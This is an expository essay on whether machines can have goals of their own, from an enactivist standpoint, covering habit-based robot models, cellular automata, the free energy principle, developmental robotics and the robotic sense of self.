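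Many biologists and philosophers would explain such behaviour by natural selection. On their account, a trait's purpose is the effect for which evolution selected it, so the bee's sting is for defending the hive, whatever happens to the bee. This explains the sting better than an account based on survival does. Froese and Ziemke object that it does not explain what makes a goal an agent's own. A history of selection explains why bees sting, but a bee with a different history could have exactly the same present organisation.

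The difficulty is clearer in human beings, who sometimes knowingly act against their own survival. A hunger striker knows that food would keep her alive but refuses it for the sake of other prisoners. Some people end their lives because they judge that going on would be worse. Enactivists generally answer that metabolism is the source of the first values but not of all of them. A person also maintains other identities, such as her habits and her place in a political movement, and she may risk her life to preserve one of these.

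This answer fits the hunger striker, and she could not value anything if she had never been alive. But being alive is then only a precondition of her commitment and does not supply the standard by which she judges that refusing food is right. Once enactivists allow that an identity other than a living body can set such a standard, they need a further argument that a machine could not acquire such an identity without a metabolism.

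## Habits and active inference as substitutes for metabolism

Engineers have found it hard to build a machine that produces its own body, so some researchers ask whether a machine could maintain something else instead. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) consider patterns of behaviour in *The Problem of Meaning*. People maintain these as well as their bodies, and a hunger striker puts her commitments before her body. If a pattern of behaviour would break down unless an agent kept it up, the agent might have something to lose, and a standard of its own, without a metabolism.

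### Habits that depend on repetition

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran developed this idea in their book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). As *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* explains, they hold that a habit sustains itself, because having it makes a person more likely to perform it and each performance makes it more durable. Kiverstein and colleagues give smoking in the morning as one example.

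*Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* treats habits as the counterpart, in behaviour, of self-producing cells. Suppose a woman smokes every day with her coffee. The smell of the coffee makes her want a cigarette, and she reaches without looking for the packet beside the kettle, which is there because she smoked yesterday and bought more. If she spends two months in hospital, nobody replaces the packet, she loses the habit of reaching for it, and the smell of coffee stops making her want a cigarette. Her smoking habit is precarious in the same sense as a cell, since each of its parts would run down if the others stopped sustaining it.

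A habit also sets a standard for whether things go well or badly. If a smoker finds her packet empty, her morning has gone wrong by that standard, even though not smoking is better for her lungs. Di Paolo and his co-authors can therefore explain how something that shortens an agent's life can still matter to it, which is difficult for a theory that bases all value on metabolism.

But the woman may also want to give up smoking. Her own standard then conflicts with the one set by the habit, so a self-sustaining pattern in someone's behaviour is not automatically one of her purposes. The book addresses this by considering an agent's whole repertoire of habits, which support and limit one another. On this account, things matter through their contribution to "the stability and coherence of a sensorimotor repertoire". If smoking leaves her short of breath when she runs, two of her habits conflict.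 Such conflicts explain many attempts to give up, but not all. If her friends smoke and she never runs, smoking may fit the rest of her life perfectly, and she may still decide that she ought to stop.

### From swapped sensors to habits

Di Paolo had earlier tried to make robots protect an internal condition instead of a habit. In his 2000 experiment, some simulated robots learned to approach lights again after he swapped their left and right light sensors. He based the mechanism on the homeostat, a machine the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1948. It had four linked electrical units, each with a needle. Whenever a needle left a set range, its unit switched to a new random setting, and this continued until the machine chanced on settings that kept all the needles in range. The homeostat could therefore recover from damage that Ashby had not prepared it for, such as a reversed connection.

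In Di Paolo's robots, simulated neurons took the place of the needles. He selected the robots both for approaching lights and for keeping their neurons in range, hoping the two would come to depend on each other.

People who wear inverting goggles also adapt after a while, but they need to see where they are going, whereas the robots did not need light for anything. Only the selection process had connected approaching lights with stable neurons. In 2003 Di Paolo suggested giving robots a mechanism "for acquiring a way of life, that is, with habits". The robot would then stabilise the behaviour itself, and nobody would have to connect an internal range with the right behaviour.

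### Traces that steer and fade

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) turned this suggestion into a working model in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. They compare it to a footpath across grass. The more people use the path, the less grass grows on it, and the more likely the next walker is to take it.

In the model, a robot's state consists of the current values of all its sensors and motors, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For a robot with one light sensor and one motor, the state is a point in a square. As the robot moves, the program places nodes along the path the state takes. Each node records a position in the square, the direction and speed at which the state was changing there, and a weight *w*, which starts at 0.

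A node affects the robot only when the robot's state is close to it. If *r* is the distance between them, the closeness is

*c* = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 *r*²)).

This equals 1 when the state is exactly at the node, 0.5 at a distance of 0.033, and almost nothing at a distance of 0.1. The weight then changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*c*.

A node thus loses one unit of weight per unit of time while the robot's state is elsewhere, and gains nine per unit of time while the state is exactly at the node. To keep its weight, a node needs an average closeness of at least 0.1, which it would have if the robot's state were at the node a tenth of the time.

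The weight determines how strongly the node can steer the robot, according to

*influence* = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025 *w*)).

A new node has an influence of 1. After 1,000 units of time without a visit, its influence is about 0.15. Frequent visits can raise it towards 2.

The robot changes its motors by the average of the changes its nodes recorded, weighted by each node's influence and its closeness to the robot's current state. Suppose that state is equally close to two nodes, one that recorded the motor speeding up at a rate of 0.2 and one that recorded it slowing down at 0.1. If both nodes are new, the motor speeds up at a rate of 0.05. If the second has faded to an influence of 0.15, the rate is (0.2 − 0.15 × 0.1) / 1.15, or about 0.16, so the robot mostly follows the newer behaviour.

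Two further rules help the robot repeat its past behaviour. Each node pulls the motors towards its own position, which tends to bring a straying robot back to familiar states. A new node has no effect for its first ten units of time. Without this delay, the robot would mostly continue whatever it had just been doing, and older nodes would have little influence on it. The model contains no reward and no description of a goal.

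### What the robots kept doing

In the first experiment, a simulated robot could move only forwards and backwards along a line with a lamp on it. For 20 units of time, a separate program drove it back and forth on one side of the lamp. When the nodes began controlling the motor, the robot kept moving back and forth at about the same pace and distance from the lamp. Egbert and Barandiaran then moved it back to its starting point, and it soon returned to this pattern.

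The robot could not have learned every routine. If the training program had made it swing widely for ten seconds and then narrowly for ten, the robot could not have repeated the change, because nothing it sensed would have shown it when to switch.

The second experiment used robots with two wheels and two light sensors in a square arena. Training programs taught them to approach a lamp directly, to approach it with a wiggle, or to turn away from it. After 100 units of time, the nodes took control. The robots kept behaving as they had been trained, including the wiggle, even though Egbert and Barandiaran moved each robot to a random place every 50 units of time. The behaviour lasted longer than the traces could have remained effective without visits, because it kept renewing the traces that produced it.

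In the third experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot but gave it 5,000 nodes created by random walks through its possible states. It still settled into repetitive patterns that depended on its body and surroundings. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* uses a later model to compare robots that see with robots that hear. Habits formed with the same sense resembled one another more than they resembled those formed with the other. The habits a robot could sustain thus depended partly on how its movements changed its sensory input.

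These untrained robots come closer than the homeostatic agents to having goals that nobody assigned. No one chose which habits the robots would form, whereas a designer had to choose the set point for a homeostatic agent's energy. The robots' designers did choose the rule that repetition strengthens a trace, but a similar rule operates in human brains and our habits are still our own.

It is less clear that anything matters to the robot. Egbert and Barandiaran also compare their model to a river basin, which channels the water that carves it. A river usually returns to its bed after a flood, but people don't think it matters to the river whether it does. Unlike the river, the robot senses and moves, but it cannot detect that a habit is fading and so cannot act to preserve it. A person who notices that her French is getting worse, by contrast, may call a friend in Lyon to practise. If one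 of the robot's habits fades, another takes its place, and no state of the program corresponds to a loss. The habit is precarious, but the robot lacks adaptivity, Di Paolo's requirement that a system detect a drift towards breakdown and act against it.

The habit model avoids a common objection to simulated life, that simulated membranes hold in no chemicals and simulated meals provide no nourishment. A habit is a way of acting, so a machine that acts can have one without simulating it. If an engineer ran the same program on a wheeled robot, the robot would actually drive back and forth in front of a lamp.

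### Self-maintaining patterns on a grid

*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), by Gautier Hamon, Mayalen Etcheverry, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, describes Sensorimotor Lenia, in which the researchers looked for agents that have no separate body or controller. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change by the same rule, according to the cells around them. In the version called Lenia, each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. The program raises that number if a weighted average of the neighbouring cells is close to a certain value, say 0.15, and lowers it otherwise.

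Under most such rules, a patch of non-zero cells soon disappears or spreads over the grid. Under a few, it keeps its shape as it moves across the grid, although no part of the program represents the patch as a single thing. Hamon and colleagues wanted patches that could also cope with obstacles, regions where nothing could grow. When a patch runs into an obstacle, it loses cells on that side and has to reorganise before it can move on.

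Hamon and colleagues used a program to search for suitable rules and starting patterns. The program set a target a little beyond what earlier patches had reached, adjusted the rule to bring a patch closer to it, and gradually added obstacles. Randomly chosen rules rarely produce a patch of this kind, but the researchers report that their method finds such patches systematically. The patches also survived conditions not included in the search, such as changes of scale and cells that updated at random times.

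These patches are more precarious than the robot's habits, because they can lose their shape completely and never recover it. Unlike a boulder, they also behave differently when damaged. But they have no needs in Hans Jonas's sense, since they take nothing in. Lenia's cells gain and lose value without drawing on any supply, so a patch can rebuild a lost side without finding new material, whereas a bacterium that loses part of its membrane has to find material to replace it.

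### Free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a more general account of how things persist, called the free energy principle. It starts from the fact that a living thing occupies only a small part of the range of states it could be in. Fish are nearly always in water, and human bodies are nearly always at about 37°C. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, gives the example of a body temperature of 45°C, which is very improbable for a living person and would probably be fatal.

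Friston measures improbability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. An event with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. The word does not imply that anybody feels surprised. To persist, an organism must keep the surprisal of what it senses low, but it cannot calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its sensations. It can instead reduce variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprisal:

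*F* = *D*[ *q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*) ] − ln *p*(*o*).

Here *o* is what the agent senses and *s* is the hidden state behind it. The agent's model, *p*, gives the probability of each state and each sensation, and *q* is its current estimate of the hidden state. The first term measures how far this estimate is from the best one the model allows, and it is never negative. The second term is the surprisal. *F* can also be written in a form that the agent can calculate without knowing either term separately.

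Active inference is the family of models in which an agent lowers free energy through both perception and action. Perception improves the estimate, which reduces the first term, and action changes what the agent senses, which can reduce the second.

Suppose a lizard has a model in which its most probable body temperature is 37°C. To keep the sums simple, let this expectation and the lizard's sense of temperature each have a standard deviation of one degree. Apart from a constant,

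*F* = ½(*o* − μ)² + ½(μ − 37)²,

where *o* is the temperature it senses and μ is its estimate of its actual temperature. After a cold night, it senses 33°C while its estimate is still 37°C.

| What the lizard does | Sensed (°C) | Estimate (°C) | Error of estimate | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wakes up | 33 | 37 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Revises its estimate | 33 | 35 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
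| Warms up in the sun | 35 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Revises its estimate | 35 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warms up further | 36 | 36 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the lizard continues like this, both temperatures approach 37°C and the free energy approaches zero. With perception alone, it would have stopped at the second row, with the best available estimate of its temperature but no reason to move into the sun.

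In this model, an expectation takes the place of a need. A weather forecaster who expects sunshine and sees rain changes her forecast, but the lizard's model keeps expecting 37°C, so the lizard has to change its temperature. The expected temperature therefore functions like the set point in a homeostatic agent. A lizard inherits this expectation, but a robot's designer would have to supply it, unless the robot could acquire expectations as it acquires habits, through its own history of acting.

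### Pendulums and simulated bacteria

Kiverstein and colleagues propose to combine habits with active inference. They first have to deal with how widely the free energy principle applies. For example, when two pendulum clocks hang from the same beam, each shakes the beam slightly and disturbs the other, until their pendulums swing in step. One can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's motion and reducing free energy. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference and agree that it is only a description.

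They distinguish it from adaptive active inference, in which an agent compares plans, or sequences of actions, and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy, the free energy likely to result from the plan. A plan's expected free energy is low if the agent expects the plan to lead to sensations it prefers (high instrumental value) and to teach it something (high epistemic value). For example, a robot that does not know which of two corridors leads to its charger does not recharge its battery by reading a sign. But the sign removes one bit of uncertainty, so a plan that starts with reading it can be better than guessing.

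In 2020 Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley simulated a bacterium that chose in this way between running straight ahead and tumbling into a new direction. It tumbled while still learning what tumbling did, and ran when it expected running to take it towards a higher concentration of food. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that changes in free energy could measure how well such an agent is doing. Free energy would fall when things were going well, as they did for our lizard, and rise when they were going badly. Other researchers have used the same measure to model valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling.

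Kiverstein and colleagues connect this with habits using the Markov blanket, the set of states through which the inside and outside of a system affect each other. They propose that each part of a habit has its own blanket, and that the actions of one part produce the sensations that another part expects. When the smoker reaches for the packet, for example, she ends up with a cigarette in her hand, which she expects to feel when she strikes a match. The habit continues as long as each part produces what the next one expects. They describe this proposal as informal and leave the mathematical model to future research.

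Kiverstein and colleagues conclude that reducing expected free energy "could serve as an intrinsic norm for an artificial agent". The simulated bacterium gives this limited support by showing that a program can use changes in free energy to determine when to switch activities. But the bacterium's preference for rising concentrations was built into the model, it had no habits whose loss could threaten it, and it exchanged no matter or energy with its surroundings. Kiverstein and colleagues themselves raise the objection that such an agent may only model autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may have no intelligence.

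Kiverstein and colleagues also hope that habits will solve the relevance problem. Most active inference models receive a fixed list of possible actions from their designers, so they don't explain how an agent would narrow down its options in an ordinary kitchen. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that an agent with habits rarely faces an unlimited choice, because its past has already made some things stand out. This is plausible for a cook reaching for the salt. Habit helps less when something unfamiliar matters, such as a jockey's quarrel before a race, because it would lead a bettor to study the usual facts.

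### Steady states and life histories

In 2022 Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued that the free energy principle, in its current form, is incompatible with the enactive approach. Their main objection, which concerns history, is that the usual mathematics assumes a system tends towards a non-equilibrium steady state. Energy and matter may keep flowing through such a system, but the probability of finding it in any particular state no longer changes.

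Suppose our smoker smoked every day from age 20 to 40 and has not smoked since. She is now 60, so she has smoked on half the days since she was 20. The chance that she will smoke today is close to zero because she quit at 40, though that average would be a good guide if her life were in a steady state. Di Paolo and his co-authors think living things change in this way all the time, as they grow, learn skills and take up tools. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly grows new organs and eats different food, so the set of states it can be in has changed.

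They take this to be part of what adaptivity means. An organism that is drifting towards breakdown changes how it interacts with its surroundings, so a steady state no longer describes it. The theory would therefore be least accurate when an organism is acting to prevent its own breakdown.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent which explores must sometimes increase its free energy for a while. Its dynamics would be metastable, meaning that it would move between patterns of activity without settling permanently into any, and its past could affect which pattern came next. They admit that they know of no formal model of this.

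They add that a scientific model can be useful without being true at every moment. An organism might break the steady-state assumption for a time and still satisfy it on average. This is a fair defence of a model that predicts an animal's usual temperature, but a weaker defence of a theory of adaptivity, which is supposed to explain the exceptions.

Bogotá has a better answer to the mathematical objection. He points out that another formulation of the free energy principle assigns probabilities to whole paths through time instead of to single states. This version does not require a steady state, so the smoker's life can count as one path with a change in the middle. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer had discussed only the state-based version, which most of the literature used.

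The critics also object to using Markov blankets as boundaries, because a scientist decides where to draw a blanket, whereas a cell makes its own membrane. Vicente Raja and colleagues illustrate this with the two clocks. Friston's supporters treat the beam as the blanket between the pendulums, but they could equally have chosen the outermost atoms of each pendulum. Bogotá accepts that a blanket is part of a model, not something an organism produces. He suggests that a scientist should first use the enactive approach to work out what belongs to the organism, and then draw the blanket around it.

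This makes the two theories compatible, but it weakens the proposal for artificial agents. Bogotá holds that organisms behave as if they were reducing free energy, but literally make sense of their surroundings. If he is right, an engineer could build a machine that fits the mathematics perfectly without giving it a standpoint. Kiverstein and colleagues make a stronger claim, that an agent's autonomy is a real property that the mathematics can represent accurately.

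Miguel Aguilera and colleagues raised a further difficulty in 2021. They studied simple systems whose behaviour they could calculate exactly, and found that the principle's assumptions held only if agent and environment influenced each other symmetrically. Enactivists require an asymmetry between the two, as when a gull tilts its wings to use the wind. Kiverstein and colleagues again reply that a model can be useful even when real systems depart from its assumptions, but they list the issue among those that need more work.

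### Saving and restoring a habit

Even a good model of habits might not give a machine anything to lose, because an engineer can save and restore its software. Suppose a wheeled robot has spent a year developing a habit of circling a lamp. The engineer copies its nodes to a disk, then keeps the robot in the dark until the habit fades. When she restores the copy the next morning, the robot circles the lamp as it did before.

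A backup does not show that the habit was never precarious, because it makes a loss reversible without preventing it. Dancers who stop rehearsing a ballet lose the ability to perform it, even if they can later relearn it from a film. The robot's habit likewise faded in the dark, and the robot could not have restored it by itself.

Copies also raise the question of what the robot would be maintaining. If the engineer loads the same nodes into ten robots, each has to circle its own lamp to keep its own traces strong. If nine stop, the habit survives as a type, but each of those nine still loses its own habit. Similarly, one twin can forget a song that both learned as children while the other keeps singing it.

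A more serious doubt is that the traces in Egbert and Barandiaran's model fade only because the equation for the weight includes a −1. If the engineer deleted that term, unused traces would keep their strength indefinitely and the robot would still run, though its old habits would be harder to replace. In a brain, traces fade without any such term, because the proteins at the connections between neurons break down within days or weeks and the cells must keep replacing them. The −1 looks more like the feature that erases a phone after ten wrong passcodes, which an engineer added and could remove.

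An engineer could build the fading into the hardware. The main memory of most computers already stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, and a circuit restores every charge many times a second. She could change the circuit to restore only the charges the robot had recently used in moving about. The habit would then physically decay unless the robot performed it. She could also make the habit impossible to copy. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described "mortal computation", in which what a machine has learned depends on the peculiarities of its own hardware and is lost when that hardware fails.

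The robot that forgets by subtraction and the one that forgets by leakage might behave identically. Anyone who thinks only the second has something at stake must explain why the leak matters. They could answer that leakage happens to the robot's own material, whereas subtraction is a rule somebody wrote. But somebody also designed the circuit that leaks charge, and neither robot repairs its memory chips.

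## Growing up in a body among other people

The robots that formed habits in front of a lamp did so alone, whereas a child forms habits among people who feed her, take scissors away from her and tell her what she wants before she can say it. Hubert Dreyfus thought a machine could act intelligently in our world only if its program included a model of a human body and culture. Some roboticists hoped to avoid writing such a model by giving a machine a childlike body and letting it learn the rest from the people around it.

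### Elmer and Elsie

A robot could acquire a human-like Umwelt only if it can have an Umwelt at all. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter described two small machines called Elmer and Elsie, which he compared to tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors, and two radio valves in place of a brain. In the dark, a tortoise crawled in loops until it detected a light. It then headed for the light but turned away if it became too bright. When its battery ran low, its circuits grew less sensitive, so the bright lamp in its hutch no longer repelled it, and it went in and recharged. Walter wrote that the machines gave "an eerie impression of purposefulness, independence and spontaneity".

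Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, considers the case that such a machine has an Umwelt. If an Umwelt requires only a functional cycle between sensors and motors, the tortoise has one. Winfried Nöth, who studies signs and their meaning, also noted that robots and animals both sense only part of their surroundings, respond selectively to what they sense, and can form internal representations of it.

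Emmeche objects that by this standard the governor that regulates a steam engine would also have an Umwelt, which he finds absurd. By Umwelt he means an experienced world, and he thinks a functional cycle supports one only if it belongs to a living subject. He admits that an opponent could fairly accuse him of assuming his conclusion, but replies that the opponent makes an assumption too, that only outwardly observable features count.

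He has a better argument about evidence. Like Jonas, he reasons from our own case to a dog's, but he adds that a dog's brain shares an evolutionary origin with ours. A robot has no such ancestry, so lifelike behaviour alone does not justify the same inference. This is a reason to be cautious about robots, but not to deny that they have experiences. Shared ancestry can also be a weak guide. Octopuses' large brains evolved separately from ours, yet many people credit them with experience, partly because of how they behave. Still, a robot's behaviour is weaker evidence than an octopus's, because engineers often design robots to seem lifelike, while nobody designed octopuses to seem clever.

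Roboticists call a robot situated if it responds directly to its surroundings instead of working from an abstract description. Emmeche calls robots only partly situated because they do this without experiencing a world. He also suggests that experience helps organise an animal's movements, and that a machine without it might never move as gracefully as higher animals. In 2001 he pointed out that no robot came close to a person catching a ball on a tennis court. But in 2024 a robot arm built by Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people, though it lost every match against advanced players. Emmeche could reply that this is only one skill in one setting. He acknowledged that his suggestion was unproven and might be impossible to verify.

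### A robot brought up at home

The humanoid robots Cog and Infanoid had heads, arms and torsos roughly like ours, and their designers wanted them to learn from human caregivers. The cognitive scientist Jordan Zlatev argued in 2001 that a robot of this kind might come to mean things by its words. It would need a suitable body, motivation and memory, and it would have to take part in a community's activities. It would also need to develop in stages, building each new skill on earlier ones with help from its surroundings.

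*On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (Ziemke, 2002) extends this into a thought experiment. A family buys a robot that looks like a child, and it learns the names of the people in the house and of the dog. It plays with the neighbours' children, comes home with phrases that nobody in the family taught it, and perhaps goes to school. Eventually nobody can tell its behaviour from a human's. No engineer taught the robot what to call the dog, which complicates Nöth's view that a machine's signs never refer to purposes of its own because its goals always come from the engineer who designed it and the user who switches it on.

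Ziemke nevertheless thinks the robot's words would mean nothing to the robot itself. He relies partly on John Searle's argument that running a program can never amount to understanding, and partly on the difference between a robot's body and a child's. A child's body and brain grow together from a single cell, whereas only the software of Cog and Infanoid developed, in bodies that stayed as engineers had assembled them.

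Growth affects what a child learns and when. A newborn sees clearly only at about the distance of the face of someone holding her, so she starts with faces, and as her arms get longer she has to keep adjusting how she reaches. Engineers can imitate this by starting a robot with a blurred camera and locked joints, then gradually sharpening the picture and freeing the joints. But this doesn't make the robot's body produce itself, as a child's does, and that is what matters most to Ziemke. His objection would therefore apply to a robot however closely its development imitated a child's, but not to a bacterium, which has no childhood. He concludes that self-producing artificial systems would be a more natural route to artificial minds, though those minds would be very unlikely to resemble ours.

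A manufactured part can come to feel like part of the body a person lives in, even though it did not grow with that body. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) describes an experiment by Kieliba and colleagues in which people wore an extra robotic thumb. After five days of training, the wearers controlled the thumb better and felt more strongly that it belonged to them. Their brains also represented the natural fingers of that hand less distinctly than before. But the thumb was added to a body that was already alive, so the experiment does not show whether anything could live in a wholly manufactured body in the same way.

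### Teaching a robot in stages

Developmental roboticists try to reproduce some of the order in which infants learn. A robot might first move its arms at random and learn where each command puts its hand. It can then reach for things and find their boundaries by pushing them, as Metta and Fitzpatrick's robot did. Once it can pick out objects, a person can begin to name them. The designers plan this sequence, but at each stage the robot gains the experience it needs for the next.

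Naming depends on joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing. If a caregiver says "cup" while a robot is looking at the window, it may link the word to the window. In 2003 Yukie Nagai and colleagues described a robot that learned to follow a person's gaze without anyone telling it when it was right. The robot looked at the person's face and then turned to look for an object. Whenever it found one, it strengthened the link between the image of the face and the movement it had just made.

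This works because the robot's mistakes are spread across different movements. Suppose a caregiver always looks at the same one of five objects while the others change places between trials. At first the robot finds the right object about once in five attempts. After 100 attempts with the caregiver's head at the same angle, about 20 will have strengthened the link to the correct movement. The other 80 will have strengthened links to many different movements, so the correct link becomes the strongest.

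Caregivers also shape what a robot says. In 2012 Caroline Lyon and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire asked 34 people to teach words for shapes and colours to an iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. The robot first babbled random syllables. It gradually favoured the syllables it heard most often, and when a teacher praised it, it became more likely to repeat what it had just said. Within minutes it was producing some recognisable words. It had learned the sounds of these words but not yet what they referred to.

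### A robot that says "no"

Most research on how robots learn words concerns names for things they can see or do, such as "box" or "push". But "no" is among the first words many children say, and people can't teach it by pointing. In *Enactivism and Robotic Language Acquisition*, Förster (2019) looks back on two experiments in which an iCub learned the word from people who did not know they were teaching it.

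Förster and his colleagues gave the robot a simple program that randomly assigned it likes and dislikes among the objects and changed them between sessions. The robot reached for what it liked, and frowned and turned away from what it disliked. The researchers told the participants that the robot had preferences but asked them only to teach it the names of objects.

The researchers tested two explanations of how children learn the word "no". One is that they learn it when parents put a child's feelings into words, for example by saying "No, you don't like that" when she pushes away a spoon. The other is that they learn it when parents say "no" to forbid things. In the prohibition experiment, some objects were off limits, and participants could push the robot's arm away if it reached for one.

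The robot stored words from the participants' speech together with what it was sensing and whether its state was positive or negative. If it turned away from a box and someone said "no, you don't like it", it could store "no" with the sight of the box and its negative state. In a later session, it compared its current state with the stored examples and said the word from the closest match, without ever forming a general concept of refusal.

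In an earlier experiment, where the robot had no preferences, people had used few or no negative words. In both later experiments they used many, and the robot began to use them too. Participants did put the robot's feelings into words, and about two thirds of these remarks came while it was in a negative state. But people also often said "no" to forbid things, so the results did not rule out either explanation.

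*Robots Learning to Say 'No'* (2018) reports that, in the experiment without prohibition, coders judged 57 of the robot's 84 negative utterances, or 68%, appropriate to the situation. The results varied widely between participants. The robot's negative words were appropriate in all 7 cases with one participant but in only 7 of 19 with another, and three of the ten participants got none. The robot depended on what each person said, which may explain some of this variation.

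Praise unexpectedly made the robot's performance worse. Once the robot seemed to know some words, many participants stopped naming objects and said things like "well done" instead. The robot treated every word as a description of what it was sensing or feeling, so it tried to learn "well done" in the same way as "box". Lyon's robot had used praise as feedback, but Förster's could not distinguish being taught a word from being told that it had used one well.

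Förster considers his approach largely compatible with the enactive approach, but he does not regard the robot as autonomous in the enactive sense. It does not repair itself or resist being switched off. He cannot name any physical machine that meets this standard, and suggests that some computer viruses might come closest.

He also accepts that the robot's preferences do not meet the enactive account of value, because the program assigned them at random. But he thinks social learning needs some preferences to start from. A baby with no initial interest in faces might never have the exchanges through which she develops other interests. This is a good reason to give a robot initial preferences, but it does not show that an arbitrary preference is a need. A toddler who says "no" to a spoonful of peas wants the spoon to go away. The robot learned when people say "no", but its condition did not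 depend on whether it got the box.

### Meaning between two people

Förster's coders often relied on timing to classify the robot's utterances. A "no" right after an offer sounded like a refusal, but at another moment it could sound like a correction. The meaning they heard depended on the course of the conversation as well as on what the robot had stored with the word.

In 2007, Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed that some sense-making belongs to an interaction, and called this participatory sense-making. When people coordinate their activities, they change how each of them makes sense of things, and "new domains of social sense-making can be generated" that neither person had alone. For example, two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both step to the other. They keep blocking each other, so the interaction briefly sustains itself even though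 both want to get past.

Conversation also gives silences meaning. A three-second pause would mean nothing on a quiet walk together, but if a woman invites a friend to dinner and the friend waits that long before saying yes, the yes may sound reluctant. Even if the friend was only swallowing her tea, she now has to deal with that impression, perhaps by adding "I'd love to". Neither woman could have produced this exchange on her own.

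In a 2009 experiment, Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart tested how much an interaction can contribute. Two blindfolded people in separate rooms each moved a cursor along the same invisible line, and felt a tap whenever it met the other person's cursor, a motionless object, or a "shadow" that copied the other person's movements at a fixed distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

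About 66% of clicks came after contact with the other person's cursor, 23% after contact with the shadow and 11% after contact with the motionless object. Yet people were about as likely to click after a single contact with the cursor as after one with the shadow, so they couldn't reliably tell the two apart from one contact. They clicked more on each other because the way they interacted made their cursors meet more often. When two cursors met, both people felt a tap and turned back, so they kept meeting. When someone met a shadow, the other person felt nothing and moved on.

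Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hiroyuki Iizuka had already shown in 2008 that very simple simulated agents could find each other in the same way. This supports the idea that a social ability can depend on an interaction, but it also shows that the interaction does not require living participants. Enactivists can reply that two programs circling each other are coordinating but not making sense of anything, since it does not matter to either whether they meet. Participatory sense-making would then presuppose participants who already have a standpoint. It could help explain how such participants come to share a human world, but not how a machine without a standpoint would first acquire one.

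We can explain an interaction through its parts without denying what is new about it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo are suspicious of such explanations, but Förster disagrees and is willing to name the parts of a conversation and describe what each does. In the cursor experiment, for example, the tendency to turn back after a tap explains the result, as long as we consider both people together.

Förster suggests that a future robot could receive a reward for keeping a conversation going. This would bring it closer to an agent that maintains a social interaction, but it would also need to notice when the other person wanted to leave and, preferably, let them end the conversation.

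### Giving a robot a sense of self

In an Aeon essay, the roboticist Tony Prescott argues that the human sense of self begins with the distinction between one's own body and everything else. He thinks that an AI without a body could never have a sense of self like ours, but leaves the question open for robots. The simplest form of this sense, which philosophers call the minimal self, is the feeling that one's body is one's own and that one causes one's own actions. It requires neither reflection nor awareness of oneself as lasting through time. Even this much is useful to an animal such as an electric fish, which has to tell whether a small disturbance in the electric field around it comes from its own tail or from something it could eat.

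Robots make a similar distinction by predicting what their cameras will show after each movement. If the image changes as predicted, the robot treats the change as its own doing. Otherwise, it attributes the change to something else. Pablo Lanillos and colleagues argued that this comparison is too simple for a robot that has to recognise itself in a mirror, because another robot might happen to move in the predicted way. They added a check on whether what the robot sees depends on its own actions over time. If two robots independently choose at random whether to raise their left or right arm, they have a one in two chance of matching once, but only a one in 1,024 chance of matching ten times in a row.

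Knowing which changes it causes can also help a robot understand objects. Bechtle, Schillaci and Hafner studied this in a robot whose arm could hide an object from its camera. If the robot can predict which part of the scene its arm will cover, it can treat the object as hidden instead of gone. Philosophers have suggested that children must grasp that objects persist before they can think of themselves as persisting. According to Prescott and colleagues, the robot experiments suggest that a sense of one's own agency may be needed before one can grasp that objects persist.

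Other robots store past episodes and use them to answer questions about what they have done. Prescott and Dominey (2024) review models of this kind of autobiographical memory in *Synthesizing the temporal self*. Robots have also learned to follow a person's attention, imitate movements, and keep track of what people believe. A robot that tracks beliefs can represent that a woman thinks her keys are in the drawer, even though it has seen her son move them.

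Researchers disagree about whether a machine should model itself before it models other people. Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, argues that the self emerged as a by-product of social life, so engineers should first build machines that interpret other people's intentions, including what those people think of others. A robot would then form a model of itself partly by working out how others see it. This is plausible for traits such as shyness or generosity, which people often learn about from others, but seems less so for the basic distinction between one's own body and the rest of the world, which Prescott reports babies can make at birth.

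People may also attribute more of a self to a robot than it has. In one experiment, participants and an iCub robot took turns pressing a key that produced a beep, and the participants judged when the beep occurred. People usually perceive their own voluntary actions and the results as closer together in time than they are. The participants made the same error with the robot's key presses, but only if they believed the robot acted intentionally. This error suggests that they felt they were acting jointly with the robot. An interaction can therefore feel shared to a person whether or not the robot experiences anything.

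Prescott and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that robots still lacked much of what supports a self in animals. Few robots had skin all over their bodies, and artificial skin mostly detected contact without making it pleasant or painful. Most robots also sensed little of their internal condition. Olaf Blanke and Thomas Metzinger proposed that the simplest experience of being a self requires identifying with one's body as a whole, locating oneself in space and time, and having a point of view. Prescott and colleagues think robotics is well on the way to meeting these requirements.

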